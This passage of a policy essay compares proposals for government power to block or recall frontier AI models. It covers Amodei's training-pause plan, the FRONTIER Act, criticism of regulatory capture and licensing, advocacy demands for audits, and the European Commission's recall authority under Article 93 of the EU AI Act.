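Dario Amodei proposed a power of this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His plan would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but the plan includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. A block on training would come earlier than a block on release and would also cover models that a company meant to keep for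 its own use.

A month earlier, Politico had published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Amodei's November plan looks much stricter, so Anthropic's position will be clearer once the eventual bill text can be compared with the plan.

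David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to control. Large developers can afford lawyers and auditors and can withstand months of delay, while small ones often cannot. Some of the history fits his complaint, since OpenAI openly called for licensing of powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

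The objection is weaker against the July FRONTIER Act, which reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A start-up would fall well below both figures. The objection is also somewhat awkward for Sacks, who defended the controls on Anthropic in June, because officials who can act without published criteria are at least as open to lobbying by a favoured company as a regulator that must give reasons.

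Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued more broadly against AI licensing since 2023. He says that requiring permission in advance slows useful products, protects established companies and creates a bureaucracy that cannot keep up with the technology. He would rather rely on existing law and deal with harms as they appear. This approach works well for a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, because the customer can sue, but less well for a model that helps someone shut down a hospital network, because a lawsuit could not undo the harm.

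Other groups want more than the companies have offered. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked for mandatory independent audits and binding safety standards written by the government, not by developers. The revised FRONTIER Act would not meet these demands because it has auditors but no binding federal standards. Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) calls for a law requiring independent monitors at every company, not only at those that volunteer.

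The Center for American Progress's proposal for temporary restrictions with court review falls between these positions. It would let officials act quickly on a new danger but require them to return to a judge with evidence. An expiry date and a right to sue would be fairly easy to add to any of the four proposals.

### The European Commission's power to recall a model

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act already explicitly allows the European Commission to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission calls this a request, but a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power took effect on August 2, 2026, so the Commission could not have used it during the June dispute over Fable 5.

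The Commission may act where "necessary and appropriate". It can demand access to a model and evaluate it, for example after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a risk to the EU as a whole, the Commission can require the provider to reduce that risk. The article sets no separate test for a recall, though EU law generally requires officials to choose a measure no stricter than they need.

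A provider has more procedural protections than Anthropic did in June. The Commission must state its exact grounds and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply, although in an urgent case it can act before the provider replies. It may also open a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer changes. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. That declaration is the closest thing in the AI Act to a clearance, but it follows negotiation over a known risk rather than a test before launch. The provider can challenge a fine in the EU's courts and can probably challenge the request itself.

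The AI Act has no general exemption from Article 93 for downloadable models. The Commission could tell a provider to stop distributing the weights in Europe but, like an American agency, it would have trouble with copies that people had already saved. Its power also covers only the EU market, so a developer could withdraw a hosted model there and keep selling it in the United States.

The Commission is not publicly known to have restricted, withdrawn or recalled a model under Article 93.
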